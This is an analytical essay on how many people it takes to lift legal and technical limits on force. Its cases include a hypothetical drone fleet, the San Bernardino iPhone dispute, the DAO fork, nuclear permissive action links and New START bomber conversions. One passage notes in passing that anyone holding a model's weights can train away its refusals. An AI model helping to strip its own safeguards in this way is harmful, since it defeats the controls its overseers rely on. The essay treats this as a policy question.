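The number of people who must agree to lift a legal limit is the number needed for the easiest way to lift it, even if formal repeal would take more. If repealing a limit takes 279 people and reinterpreting it takes a president and a lawyer, a president who can achieve his aim by reinterpretation needs only one other person's agreement, plus the obedience of those who carry out the order. Requiring more people for repeal, for instance by moving a rule from a statute into the Constitution, does not strengthen a limit that the executive would not have tried to repeal anyway.

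The easiest way to lift a legal limit is useful to the executive only if it allows the action the executive wants. A waiver may cover a single weapon. The narrow reading of "hostilities" used for Libya suited an air campaign with few Americans at risk, but it could hardly have covered an invasion. Precise wording also leaves fewer readings to choose from. If a law requires three signatures, a lawyer can still claim that it intrudes on the president's constitutional power as commander in chief, but that claim is more conspicuous than a narrow reading of "hostilities."

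Defenders of legal limits can answer that reinterpretation leaves the text unchanged, so a court or a later official can revive it. Two reversals of Bush administration positions are good evidence for this. In February 2002 President Bush decided that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum standards for treating captives, did not protect al-Qaeda prisoners. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2006, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*. In August 2002 an Office of Legal Counsel opinion defined torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it matched the pain of organ failure or death. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office the following year, withdrew the opinion in June 2004, while Bush was still president. Congress did not have to pass the law against torture again because it had never been repealed.

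That is an advantage over repeal, after which supporters of a limit would have to assemble a new majority in both chambers. But the government can harm people before the limit is revived. Goldsmith's correction took 22 months and the Court's took more than four years, and neither could undo what interrogators had already done. Revival also gets harder as precedents accumulate, since each administration's lawyers can cite the last one's reading. And once a deputy secretary has cancelled a directive, its old text is no longer in force for a court to apply.

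### Counting version A

In version A of the drone example, only a statute requires the three approvals. In the United States, repealing it would take 279 people. The executive can bypass repeal if a lawyer writes that the statute does not apply, perhaps on the grounds that the emergency is too urgent or that the law invades the commander in chief's powers. The president must then adopt that view, a commander must pass on the order and an operator must fire. The first strike therefore takes four people, none of them a legislator. The five officials can protest, but their refusal does not stop the weapon.

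The executive might also follow the letter of the statute. It can dismiss the defense minister and the senior military commander, so it effectively controls two of the five votes from the start. It then needs only one more approval, from the judge, the committee chair or the inspector, to reach the required three. The inspector's may be the easiest to get. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general, and a president who can name an acting replacement can choose someone willing to give the third approval.

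The count of four applies to a single strike. Using the whole fleet of 1,000 drones requires the same president and legal opinion, but also enough willing commanders and operators to send them all into action. An operator who refuses keeps his own drones from firing until the executive replaces him.

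## How many people does it take to remove a technical limit?

Opponents of technical limits argue that someone who wants to remove a limit will attack its weakest point. Any technical limit has several parts, such as a program, a chip and a set of keys, and somebody can change each of them. If one part is easy to change, the strength of the others doesn't matter. For example, a rule requiring signatures from five institutions offers little protection if the program that counts the signatures is easy to change.

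The opponents add that the people who can remove a technical limit are usually few, junior and out of sight. Repealing a statute takes 279 people and a recorded vote, but two engineers could replace a program in an evening without telling anyone. After that, nobody else has to defy a rule. An operator who fires an altered drone in version B may not know that the limit existed, while in version A the government has to find operators willing to do something that may be a crime.

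The argument depends on whether the people who could remove the limit can refuse to do so. An engineer who alone controls a signing key, and whom the minister cannot dismiss, is as much a veto player as a legislative chamber. Most engineers in a defense ministry do not have both sole control of a key and protection from dismissal.

### The smallest number wins

As with a legal limit, the easiest route sets the number of people needed to remove a technical one:

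*N* = min(*k*, *s*, *h*)

Here *k* is the number of keyholders who must approve an action, *s* is the number of people who can together write and sign new software, and *h* is the number of technicians who can replace the part that does the checking. Breaking in or buying different weapons would each add a term, and either term could be the smallest.

Suppose *k* is 3, *s* is 2 and *h* is 50, which makes *N* 2. Raising *k* from 3 to 5, or even to 500, leaves *N* at 2, so a ministry could spend heavily on a more elaborate approval procedure without making the limit more durable. Raising *s* helps, but only up to 3, because beyond that the keyholders are the easiest route.

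The routes also differ in how many orders they cover. Three cooperative keyholders can approve an order, but the executive must ask them again for the next one, and any of them may then refuse. Installing new software removes the limit for every later order.

### Counting version B

In version B, *k* is 3. As in version A, the executive can dismiss two of the five officials, so it needs to persuade only one of the others.

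Replacing an official requires a technical step that version A lacks. Each drone stores the five officials' public keys, and a successor's signature counts only after someone adds his key to the list. Whoever controls the list could enroll five people loyal to the executive. The drones would still require three valid signatures, but the executive could always get them. Designers would normally treat a change to the list as a software update, so the security of the approvals depends on the key that signs updates.

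If the ministry holds the signing key, one engineer can edit the program and another can sign it. The edit may be as small as changing a 3 to a 0. A well-run ministry would also have reviewers and testers, but it could waive its own procedures.

A depot crew can bypass the software by fitting a new circuit board that releases the weapon without checking signatures. At half an hour per drone, modifying 1,000 drones takes 500 hours of work.

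| Route in version B | People needed | Time for all 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by keyholders | 3 of the 5 officials | Minutes, repeated for every order |
| New software, one signing key | 2 engineers | As long as the update takes to send |
| New boards, large crew | 50 technicians | 10 hours |
| New boards, small crew | 5 technicians | 100 hours |
| New boards, no crew | 1 technician | 500 hours, or 12.5 forty-hour weeks |

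The value of *h* therefore depends on the deadline. An executive that wants the whole fleet converted by tomorrow morning needs 50 technicians, but it needs only one if it can wait three months. That technician could also convert ten drones in five hours, and ten drones might be enough for the operation the executive has in mind.

These times assume that somebody has already designed and built the new boards, and that the drones will work with them. Designers can stop the drones from working with new boards by making the release mechanism require a secret stored only in the original board. Against a patient executive, this requirement would make the limit more durable than adding a sixth official would. The same idea matters for the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

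An executive who wants to act quickly needs two engineers to remove the limit, so *N* is 2. Version A took four people (the president, a lawyer, a commander and an operator). Counted the same way, version B takes five (the president, two engineers, a commander and an operator). The claim that fewer people can remove a technical limit is therefore wrong for a single strike, at least when compared with reinterpreting a statute rather than repealing it. The claim is more plausible for the whole fleet, because only the engineers have to take part in removing the limit in version B, and they do it once, while every commander and operator in version A has to accept the lawyer's reading of the statute, and some may refuse.

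### Splitting the signing key

The ministry could apply threshold authorization to the signing key as well, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for their AI chips. Suppose five people each hold a share of the key, and any three of them can sign new software. Removing the limit would then take a programmer and three signers, or three people in all if the programmer is one of the signers. This raises the overnight minimum from two people to three.

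That gain is small and may be illusory. If five engineers in one ministry office hold the shares, the minister can replace those who object, so the five amount to a single veto player. If the ministry instead holds one share, and a court, the legislature's technical staff, an independent inspector and the manufacturer hold the others, the ministry needs two of them to agree before it can change the program. It would then probably find it easiest to tamper with the board at the depot, where it employs all the technicians, so the board's physical protection is the next thing to improve.

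Splitting the key among institutions also slows routine software updates. A drone force at war may need new software every few days to cope with enemy jamming, and its commanders won't want to wait for a court's signature each time. They would ask for an emergency procedure with fewer signers, and that procedure would determine *s*. Designers can reduce the delay by putting the approval check in a small separate program that rarely changes, and requiring the split key only for changes to that program. This works if the rest of the software can't release the weapon without passing the check.

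The signers also have to know what they are signing. In 2020 intruders whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence added malicious code to software that SolarWinds was preparing for release. SolarWinds signed it as genuine, and nearly 18,000 customers installed it. A judge with a share of the key would be easier to fool than a software company. Each institution would need its own specialists to build the program from its source code and confirm that the result matched the file it was asked to sign. Without them, the engineer who prepares the file could remove the limit alone, because three honest people could sign it without knowing about the change.

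### Apple's count

The best documented count of the people needed to remove a technical limit from a real device comes from a dispute over an iPhone. On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI obtained a warrant for Farook's work iPhone but did not have its passcode. The phone's security features could erase its data after ten wrong guesses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*.

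The phone belonged to San Bernardino County, Farook's employer. The county agreed to the search, but its consent didn't help because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. The county could have cleared the passcode itself if it had used software for managing employees' phones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Bernardino iPhone hack could take up to 4 weeks, 10 employees*.

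On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to make software without the protections, and Apple refused. In its *Apple iPhone Access Motion to Compel* (2016), the U.S. Department of Justice complained that Apple had designed its products "to allow technology, rather than the law, to control access."

In a sworn declaration quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's manager of user privacy, estimated that designing, building, testing and deploying the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, with each giving "a very substantial portion" of their time. If they worked on nothing else, that would be 12 to 40 person-weeks. Apple cautioned in its motion, which emptywheel's *Working Thread Apple Response* (2016) reproduces in part, that the work was hard to estimate because nobody had done it before.

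Apple had a motive to make the job sound large, since it was arguing that the order was too burdensome, and the government had the opposite motive. The government thought existing tools might shorten the work, but it was willing to use Apple's figure. Decker, Donahue and Wilkison (2016), in *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel*, pointed out that Apple might need "as few as six of its 100,000 employees" for the task. Since both sides could argue from the same estimate, six to ten people is probably about right for a company that already has the source code and the key.

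Apple was less consistent about how much work a second phone would take. In February it argued that each further request would take almost as much work as the first. In March, Neuenschwander swore that adapting the finished software to another phone of the same model would probably take minutes. His declaration was filed with one by an Apple lawyer, the *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna* (2016). Neuenschwander's estimate is more convincing because he explained that Apple makes one operating system for each model and then adds a signature for the individual device. For a fleet of identical drones, this means that nearly all the labor of removing a limit goes into the first one.

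In a footnote, Decker and colleagues also suggested an alternative that would need less of Apple's labor. They noted that the FBI could not modify the phone's software without Apple's source code and electronic signature, which the government had not requested because it expected Apple to like that even less. If Apple handed these over, the FBI's own programmers could do the rest.

### Whether a court could order the work

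The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to exercise their other powers. It cited a 1980 case in which an appeals court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to program its computers to trace calls. Apple replied that no court had ever used the act to make a company build software for the government. On February 29, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused the government a similar order for a different iPhone.

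An order to Apple would still have needed engineers to carry it out. Neuenschwander swore that the overwhelming majority of Apple's employees lacked the skill to do the work. Elmer-DeWitt (2016), in *Will Apple Go the Way of Lavabit?*, cited a *New York Times* report that some of the company's top encryption engineers had threatened to resist or quit. If enough of them had done so, they would have had a veto that no statute gave them. But courts can pressure a company in that position. Stanford CIS's *Apple Encryption Engineers, if Ordered to Unlock iPhone, Might Resist* reports that a judge had imposed daily penalties on the email service Lavabit for withholding its encryption keys.

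No court settled the question, because the FBI found another way in and dropped the case in late March. Meyer (2016) reported in *FBI Paid Hackers To Help Crack San Bernardino iPhone* that the FBI had paid researchers a one-time fee for an undisclosed flaw. Techdirt's *Small Australian Company Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's IPhone For The FBI* (2021) relayed a *Washington Post* account that two hackers at Azimuth Security had cracked the phone together.

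The easiest route thus took two specialists rather than six to ten, and it did not require Apple's agreement. Yet the lock had kept the FBI out for almost four months, even though the FBI had a warrant and the consent of the phone's legal owner. It held because the signing key belonged to a company willing to fight in court. If the FBI had owned the key, it would not have needed outside hackers or a court order.

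Apple could also repair flaws that outsiders found, and Neuenschwander described a constant contest between its engineers and the attackers. A ministry that wants to remove a limit on its own drones has no reason to repair a flaw that helps it do so.

### A vote to change unchangeable code

Some designers have tried to avoid the weak point by giving nobody the signing key. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Programs on it can hold and pay out its currency, ether, and the project advertised them as "unstoppable." In the spring of 2016 an investment fund called The DAO raised $150 million in ether through one of these programs. Under the fund's terms, the code prevailed over any conflicting description of the fund.

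That June, somebody noticed that the program paid out a withdrawal before it updated the balance, and used the mistake to withdraw the same money repeatedly. The thief took about $60 million, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026). A delay built into the fund kept the thief from spending the money for about a month, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue over what to do.

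Developers proposed a "hard fork," a change to the ledger's rules. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move the fund's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract that paid refunds. This would override the result of the fund's program without repairing the program.

In *To fork or not to fork*, written for the Ethereum Foundation, Wilcke (2016) explained that neither the foundation nor "any other single entity" could decide whether to fork. A vote of ether holders, weighted by how much they held, would set the default in Geth, the foundation's software for running the network. People who installed the new version without choosing a side would follow that default. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87 percent in favor as of the last update, but holders of only a small fraction of all ether voted. Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, an account by opponents of the fork,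 calls the vote "highly questionable" and objects that investors in the fund had an obvious interest in the result.

The fork took effect on July 20 and moved about 12 million ether. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85 percent of miners, who ran the computers that extended the ledger, had joined it. Many worked through pools whose operators chose the software, so fewer people made the decision than joined the fork. In one pool, 65 percent of the vote went against the fork, but the operators joined anyway because they expected the old ledger to become worthless.

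It did not. Those who refused kept running the original rules, under the name Ethereum Classic, and on their ledger the fork never happened.

The "unstoppable" code lasted about five weeks after enough people wanted to overrule it. But removing the limit took a public campaign, a vote and the cooperation of most miners, which looks more like a referendum than an evening's work by two engineers. This is good evidence that removing a technical limit can require many people's agreement when no single person controls the machines. Myers, in *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law*, concludes from the split that "human choice determines which code is law," and adds that the choice can be very slow when enough people are involved. Network operators, for example, have been adopting IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, for more than two decades and have not finished.

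This sort of protection is poorly suited to a drone fleet. The miners who refused the fork owned their computers and could keep using them under the old rules. In version B, an official who refuses to sign owns no drones, and the ministry can update all 1,000 without him.

The state can also pressure anyone within its reach. *In DeFi, code is not law*, by the lawyer Preston Byrne, argues that code is subordinate to the legal system, especially where the law can reach the person running it. Byrne grants that enforcement can become prohibitively expensive against programs that have no administrator. The keyholders of a national drone fleet would probably all live in the country that owns it, so an executive that failed to persuade them could ask a court to order them to sign.

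### What a proof adds

Better programming might have prevented the theft, which exploited a flaw in The DAO's code. It would not have prevented the fork, because the developers overrode that code from outside.

Formal verification is the most demanding way to improve the programming. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the program meets it, and a separate program checks the proof. The proof covers every input within its scope, while tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. For version B, the specification might require three different enrolled officials to sign an order before the software releases a weapon. The proof would rule out mistakes such as counting one official's signature three times.

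Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make verification less expensive, because a model can write the proofs and a small, trustworthy checker can reject the wrong ones.

Engineers may call a program "verified" after proving only a narrow property, such as that it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is valuable protection against an intruder, but it is far from proving that an entire drone will obey its approval rule.

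Even a complete proof applies only to the program it describes, so it does not cover any other program the ministry installs. Verification matters more when the ministry does not hold the signing key. The ministry must then break in by exploiting flaws, as the FBI's contractors did, and verification can remove those flaws.

Designers could also use proof-carrying code, building a device that rejects any update without a proof that the new program still requires three signatures. This would restrict even the people who hold the signing key, though it would not stop the depot crew from replacing the board. The key holders would try to exploit gaps in the specification, for instance by enrolling three keys of their own, so the specification would have to cover enrollment as well.

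### Needed for skill or needed for consent

Removing a technical limit may take people with a rare skill, such as Apple's six to ten engineers, or people whose consent the system requires, such as keyholders, whether or not they can program. AI reduces the number of people needed for their skill much faster than the number needed for their consent.

AI agents now do a large share of the programming and testing that Apple estimated would take two to four weeks, so one or two engineers might manage a comparable job today. Engineers who object would lose most of their power to obstruct it. The threats to quit at Apple mattered because the company had few people who could replace those who left, and a ministry with capable AI agents would have less to fear from a resignation. The skill needed to remove limits inside an AI model is already common. Anyone who has the model's weights can train away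 its refusals, so a supplier has a reason to keep the weights on its own servers.

AI can supply a missing signature only by helping somebody steal the key or break the cryptography. Breaking a signature scheme can take little computing power once somebody has found the weakness. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) described an attack on Rainbow, a scheme from 2005 that was a finalist for a US standard. An ordinary laptop could work out a signer's secret key for the smallest version of Rainbow in about a weekend. Finding the attack took a skilled cryptographer, and AI that can do part of such work would make similar attacks possible for more people.

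When attacks of this kind become easier, easier proofs do not fully make up for it. A proof can show that a drone checks signatures exactly as the scheme prescribes, but if the scheme is weak, the drone will still accept a forgery. Designers can require each official to sign under two unrelated schemes, so that a forger has to break both. They need to do this before the drones enter service, because once the ministry wants the limit gone, it is unlikely to approve the upgrade.

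AI makes removing the limit easier for a ministry that holds its own signing key, since fewer engineers have to cooperate and the proofs don't prevent it. For a ministry without the key, the effect depends on whether verification removes flaws faster than attackers find them, which is still an open question. AI has changed the depot route least, because someone still has to open each drone and fit the new board. At half an hour per drone, the fleet takes 500 hours.

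## Whom do the locks on nuclear weapons bind?

The drone fleet in version B is invented, but the United States has kept coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), on nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. They are the best-known technical limit on force to have lasted for decades. Their relevance to a government that wants to remove a limit depends on whom their designers meant to stop.

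### Bombs on allied runways

In 1960 the United States began sending many more nuclear weapons to Europe, some for allied forces to deliver in a war. The weapons were supposed to stay in American custody. That December, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases and came home critical of the arrangements, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). Stevens was an engineer at Sandia, which designs the nonnuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

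By one account, the visiting committee found a foreign pilot in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons. The only sign of US control was an 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist traveling with the committee, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead. The committee worried that the United States had legally "lost possession" of weapons on allied aircraft, according to a National Security Archive briefing reposted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020).

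Earlier that year, Sandia engineers had shown Agnew a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Its inventor, Don Wilkes, had designed it to prevent accidents, but Agnew realized that it could also keep a weapon locked until someone in authority supplied the code.

Three high-level committees studied the idea in 1961, and some of their studies concluded that guards and procedures were enough. The armed services also objected to the original name, "prescribed action link," and had it changed to "permissive action link."

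In National Security Action Memorandum 160, dated June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which included weapons based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. This option cost about $23 million, and Wiesner expected installation to finish in August 1964.

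Wiesner listed four aims that a lock might serve, in order of technical difficulty:

1. Stopping a single deranged person.
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or a war.
4. Making a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seized it.

He thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from unauthorized use. Full protection against seizure would need a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. None of the four aims was to restrain the president, to whom he was writing.

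### Fifteen years of reluctance

Officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them, and they feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon (Bellovin, 2004, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*). The fear of failure had some basis, because the batteries that powered the early equipment were unreliable. Sandia sent two engineers to Europe to help fix the problems, which calmed some of the anger, but Stevens recalls retired and serving officers snubbing him over the locks long afterward.

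Civilians had their own reasons to distrust military commanders. Bellovin quotes a general who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The general used to worry that Power "was not stable" and could launch the force himself under certain conditions.

Commanders in Europe dropped their opposition to the locks when they saw that locks would let them move small nuclear weapons close to the front without the risk that the Soviets would capture usable ones.

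Fitting the locks took far longer than Wiesner had forecast. In March 1963 the project received the highest national priority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. Yet in 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock. Bellovin reports that the army and air force of one of those countries apparently faced off over American nuclear weapons that year. In 1981 half of the locks in service were still mechanical combination locks.

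According to *nuclear safety* (2023), a post on the blog computers are bad, the whole arsenal did not have permissive action links (PALs) until 1987. That date cannot cover submarine missiles, because the Navy had long relied on procedures and the participation of much of the crew. Bellovin dates their control system to 1997, 35 years after Kennedy's order. By 2004, according to the blog, the government could change the codes on every weapon cryptographically.

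### From padlock to self-disabling weapon

The simplest locks of 1962 were mechanical. On certain bombs, a combination lock covered the socket where the crew had to insert a plug to arm the weapon. Larger bombs and longer-range missiles got Wilkes's electromechanical switch, which interrupted the arming circuit until it received a preset number. The Davy Crockett missile was too small to hold the planned hardware.

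A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so someone trying one every five seconds would get through them all in just under 14 hours. Later locks used six or 12 digits and limited the number of wrong guesses. If a six-digit lock allowed ten tries before disabling the weapon, a thief guessing at random would have one chance in 100,000 of unlocking it.

A skilled thief who can't guess the code might find the wires on either side of the switch and connect them. Designers at first buried the switch deep in the weapon, and sometimes gave it false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. In newer weapons, a sealed barrier surrounds the firing electronics. The arming signal can enter only through a "strong link," a switch that passes only the correct signal. Forcing the barrier breaks "weak links," parts that fail easily and leave the weapon unable to fire. On the B61 bomb, according to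 *computers are bad*, troops about to lose the weapon can pull a handle that disables it.

These features give the lock much of its strength against a thief, but they do little against the government that owns the weapon. The government can send a disabled weapon back to its own assembly plant, where technicians can repair it.

Insiders also did better in early testing. Specialists at the National Security Agency spent about two weeks trying to pick a prototype of Sandia's coded switch and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as the inventor, was not satisfied. The switch was noisy, and after some experiments he found a way to work out the code. Stevens concluded that deep knowledge of the technology might matter more in such tests than independence from the designers. Most people with that knowledge work for the weapons' owner.

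### Two people and half a code

Four-digit mechanical locks allowed a split code, in which two people each knew half the number. This is a crude version of threshold authorization, but unlike in the curve-based scheme described earlier, each person's share reveals part of the code. A person who knows two of the four digits has only 100 combinations left to try, which takes about eight minutes at five seconds each. A split code also has no backup holder, so losing either person leaves the weapon locked.

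The broader two-person rule required two qualified people, each watching the other, whenever anyone came near nuclear weapons or their controls (Blair 2015). Equipment can support the rule, for instance by placing two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both, but the rule itself is a legal limit. Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that missile crews routinely broke it by sleeping on duty and that the Air Force knowingly ignored this.

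### The eight zeros

The best-known story about a nuclear lock concerns the Minuteman, a land-based missile that entered service in 1962 and eventually numbered 1,000. Two officers in an underground center controlled a group of missiles. Before turning their keys, they had to "enable" the missiles using a panel with eight number wheels.

Bruce Blair served in one of these crews from 1972 to 1974, according to Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*. Three decades later he asked Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks. McNamara was confident that he had personally seen to their installation. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) recounts that the locks had been installed, but Strategic Air Command had set them all to zeros "in order to circumvent this safeguard," and that McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged" to learn this. Crews had a launch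 checklist that required them to make sure nobody had dialed in any other number.

The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair responded by citing the service's own manuals. According to the manual in force in June 1973, the wheels were set to 00000000 under normal conditions, and its launch checklist had no step for entering a code. A manual from March 1978 includes that step. Blair also quoted Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, which records that the command needed to remove "the launch enable code" from the launch centers.

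Critics of the story make two objections. One is that the Minuteman panel was not strictly a PAL, because it kept a missile from accepting a launch command but did not lock the warhead. This is correct, so the zeros are not evidence about the locks on bombs in Europe. Blair used the term PAL in 2004 but wrote of an "enable" panel in 2015.

The other objection, from the blog *computers are bad*, is that the zeros may date from a transitional stage, when the hardware was installed but the lock had not officially entered service. The blog relies on statements by other missile officers and the Air Force, and considers Blair's original version unlikely. But the transition would have had to last at least five years, through Blair's service and on to 1977, and he found no mention of unlock codes in any manual in the series back to 1962. His documents are strong evidence that crews already had everything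 they needed to enable their missiles, but much weaker evidence of motive, because none shows anyone choosing zeros to defeat the lock.

If Blair was right about the motive, Strategic Air Command removed a technical limit without touching the hardware, by choosing a code that every crew knew. Very few people are needed for that, since a headquarters that sets the code and writes the checklist can do it with one instruction. If the objection is right, nobody defeated a lock, and McNamara was relying on one that nobody had switched on. In both cases, procedure rather than a lock restrained the crews until 1977, and McNamara, who thought otherwise, could not see the number wheels from Washington.

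Blair had been urging the Air Force to activate the locks to guard against terrorists, but they were activated in 1977 because they helped Strategic Air Command save money by using fewer crews. The remaining officers would be on alert more often, so the command decided to let one of the two nap. That relaxed the two-person rule, and real unlock codes, sent only with a launch order, compensated for it.

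In a clearer example, users bypassed an inconvenient device, though this one protected against accidents. A version of the B61 bomb would arm only after receiving a distinctive signal, which the aging F-4 fighters that carried it on alert in Europe could not send in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the signal at the last practical moment, when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead chose to flip a bypass switch, which the designers had supplied on the bomb's case, during loading, so the aircraft stood on alert with one of the bomb's two safety features disabled.

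### The person who gives the order

An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval. This power rests largely on policy tradition, which the government first put in writing in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The codes the president carries only prove the president's identity, while the military holds the codes that unlock the weapons and keeps encrypted copies at air bases, as Bellovin describes. After officers confirm that an order is genuine, the crews get what they need to unlock the weapons.

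The lock therefore adds nobody who can refuse a launch order. Officers still have to authenticate the order, send it and turn the keys, but they would have to do that without the lock too. Unlike the keyholders in version B, no official in the nuclear chain holds a key that the president needs. Jacobson reports that no member of the Cabinet can curb a president's launch order, and Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, argued that restraining a president bent on striking first would take major changes to the launch protocol.

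A president who found the locks a nuisance could get around them without Kane's skills. Wiesner pointed out in 1962 that headquarters could release the combination to the American custodian in the field and thereby "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today." This would take only one decision and a message. Kennedy's signature on a memorandum had created the policy, so a president could also sign another to replace it, or order new weapons without locks.

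Fear of a surprise attack gives even presidents who favor the locks a reason to loosen them. Between 1956 and 1960, Eisenhower approved secret instructions allowing senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack killed both the president and the vice president, according to Arms Control Today (2025). A commander who may have to act alone needs access to the codes. Each additional copy of the codes makes retaliation more certain, but it also makes it easier for subordinates to use the weapons without authorization.

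### Britain does without

Britain faced the same tradeoff and decided against PALs. In 1966 the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, advised fitting them to put the weapons under "ironclad" control. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders. Neither the navy nor the Royal Air Force fitted PALs, according to the 2007 BBC report *British nukes were protected by bike locks*. The air force's bombs stayed in service until 1998. An airman could arm one by turning a bicycle-lock key 90 degrees, without a code or a second person, as Schneier (2007) noted in *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod*.

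The submarines that now carry all of Britain's nuclear weapons have no PALs either, physical or electronic. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who oversaw policy on the command system, explains in *United Kingdom* that if the missiles needed a code from London, they would be unusable once London was destroyed. Each submarine therefore sails with all the information it needs to launch. Each new prime minister writes a sealed letter to the submarine commanders, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. A captain can open it only after a long series of checks.

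Britain controls launches through procedure instead of a code. Only the prime minister, or a deputy named in a crisis, can order a launch. Two operators handle the message at every stage. On board the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate and decode it with separate cryptographic material. These steps check whether an order is real, but they do not physically prevent a crew from launching without one. After the BBC report, the defence ministry said it was satisfied with its safeguards, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007).

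British submarines have been on continuous patrol since 1969, and there is no public record of an unauthorized launch. American weapons with locks have a similarly clean record. It is hard to credit the locks for this, because disciplined crews who never tried to launch would have produced the same record without them. The case for PALs is strongest for weapons near unreliable allies or in danger of capture, where the discipline of a country's own forces doesn't help. Britain's submarines at sea face little risk of either.

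American PALs have stayed in place mostly because presidents wanted them. They give a president more control over generals, allies and thieves while taking almost none away from the president, so every president has had a reason to keep them. No president is known to have tried to remove them, so their survival is weak evidence of how a lock would hold up against an owner who did. The closest example of an unwilling party is Strategic Air Command, which did not set the policy and still had the means to launch in its own bunkers until 1977.

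## What happened to converted bombers and submarines when their treaty expired?

New START, the 2010 arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, allows a rare direct comparison because some American weapons came under a legal limit and a technical one at the same time. The treaty capped each country's nuclear bombers and missile launchers. To comply, the US military altered some of its bombers and submarine missile tubes so they could no longer perform nuclear missions. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, but this did not undo the alterations. The expiry left the two countries without a formal nuclear arms control agreement for the first time in over 50 years, as Gebara (2026), an Air Force general, told a House subcommittee in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*.

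The treaty allowed each country up to 800 missile launchers and nuclear bombers. Each could deploy up to 700 of these, carrying up to 1,550 warheads. In September 2022 the American total was 800, according to the Congressional Research Service. That count left out 30 B-52H bombers and 56 submarine tubes that the military had disabled. With them, the total would have been 886.

By altering these weapons instead of scrapping them, the Air Force kept 30 bombers for conventional missions, and the Navy kept submarines it needed for their remaining missiles.

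### A switch, a plate and four tubes

The most detailed public description of the work on the bombers comes from a 2018 letter in which Moscow complained to Washington that the United States could easily undo its conversions. *The Wall Street Journal* published the letter, and the military news site TWZ quotes it in *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Technicians had removed each bomber's "nuclear code enabling switch" and the box that connected it, mounted an "inhibitor plate" for the switch, taken out cable connectors, and capped the bundles of wire.

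Judging by its name, the switch helped the crew send an enabling code to the weapons. If so, the conversion applied the principle behind nuclear weapons' coded locks to the aircraft.

The Navy sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines and removed some of the tubes' internal parts, as described in TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Russian officials complained about these changes too, and worried that they could not regularly check whether the Navy had reversed them.

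Washington said its conversions complied with the treaty. Russia had an interest in finding fault with them, but American officials later confirmed that the bombers, at least, would be easy to change back. "We know how to do it and it's relatively easy," Brian Knight of the Air Force's B-52 program office told reporters in 2024 (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 flier at an aerospace think tank, thought the wiring was probably still in place.

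The United States chose how to restrict its own bombers, and it had good reason to choose a method it could reverse if the treaty ended. Russia could object to the method but took no part in the conversions.

### $150,000 per bomber

The Air Force estimated in 2024 that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 B-52 bombers would cost $4.5 million, or about $150,000 each. The total is about 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for the B-52, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) of that year's Senate defense bill lists as $2 billion.

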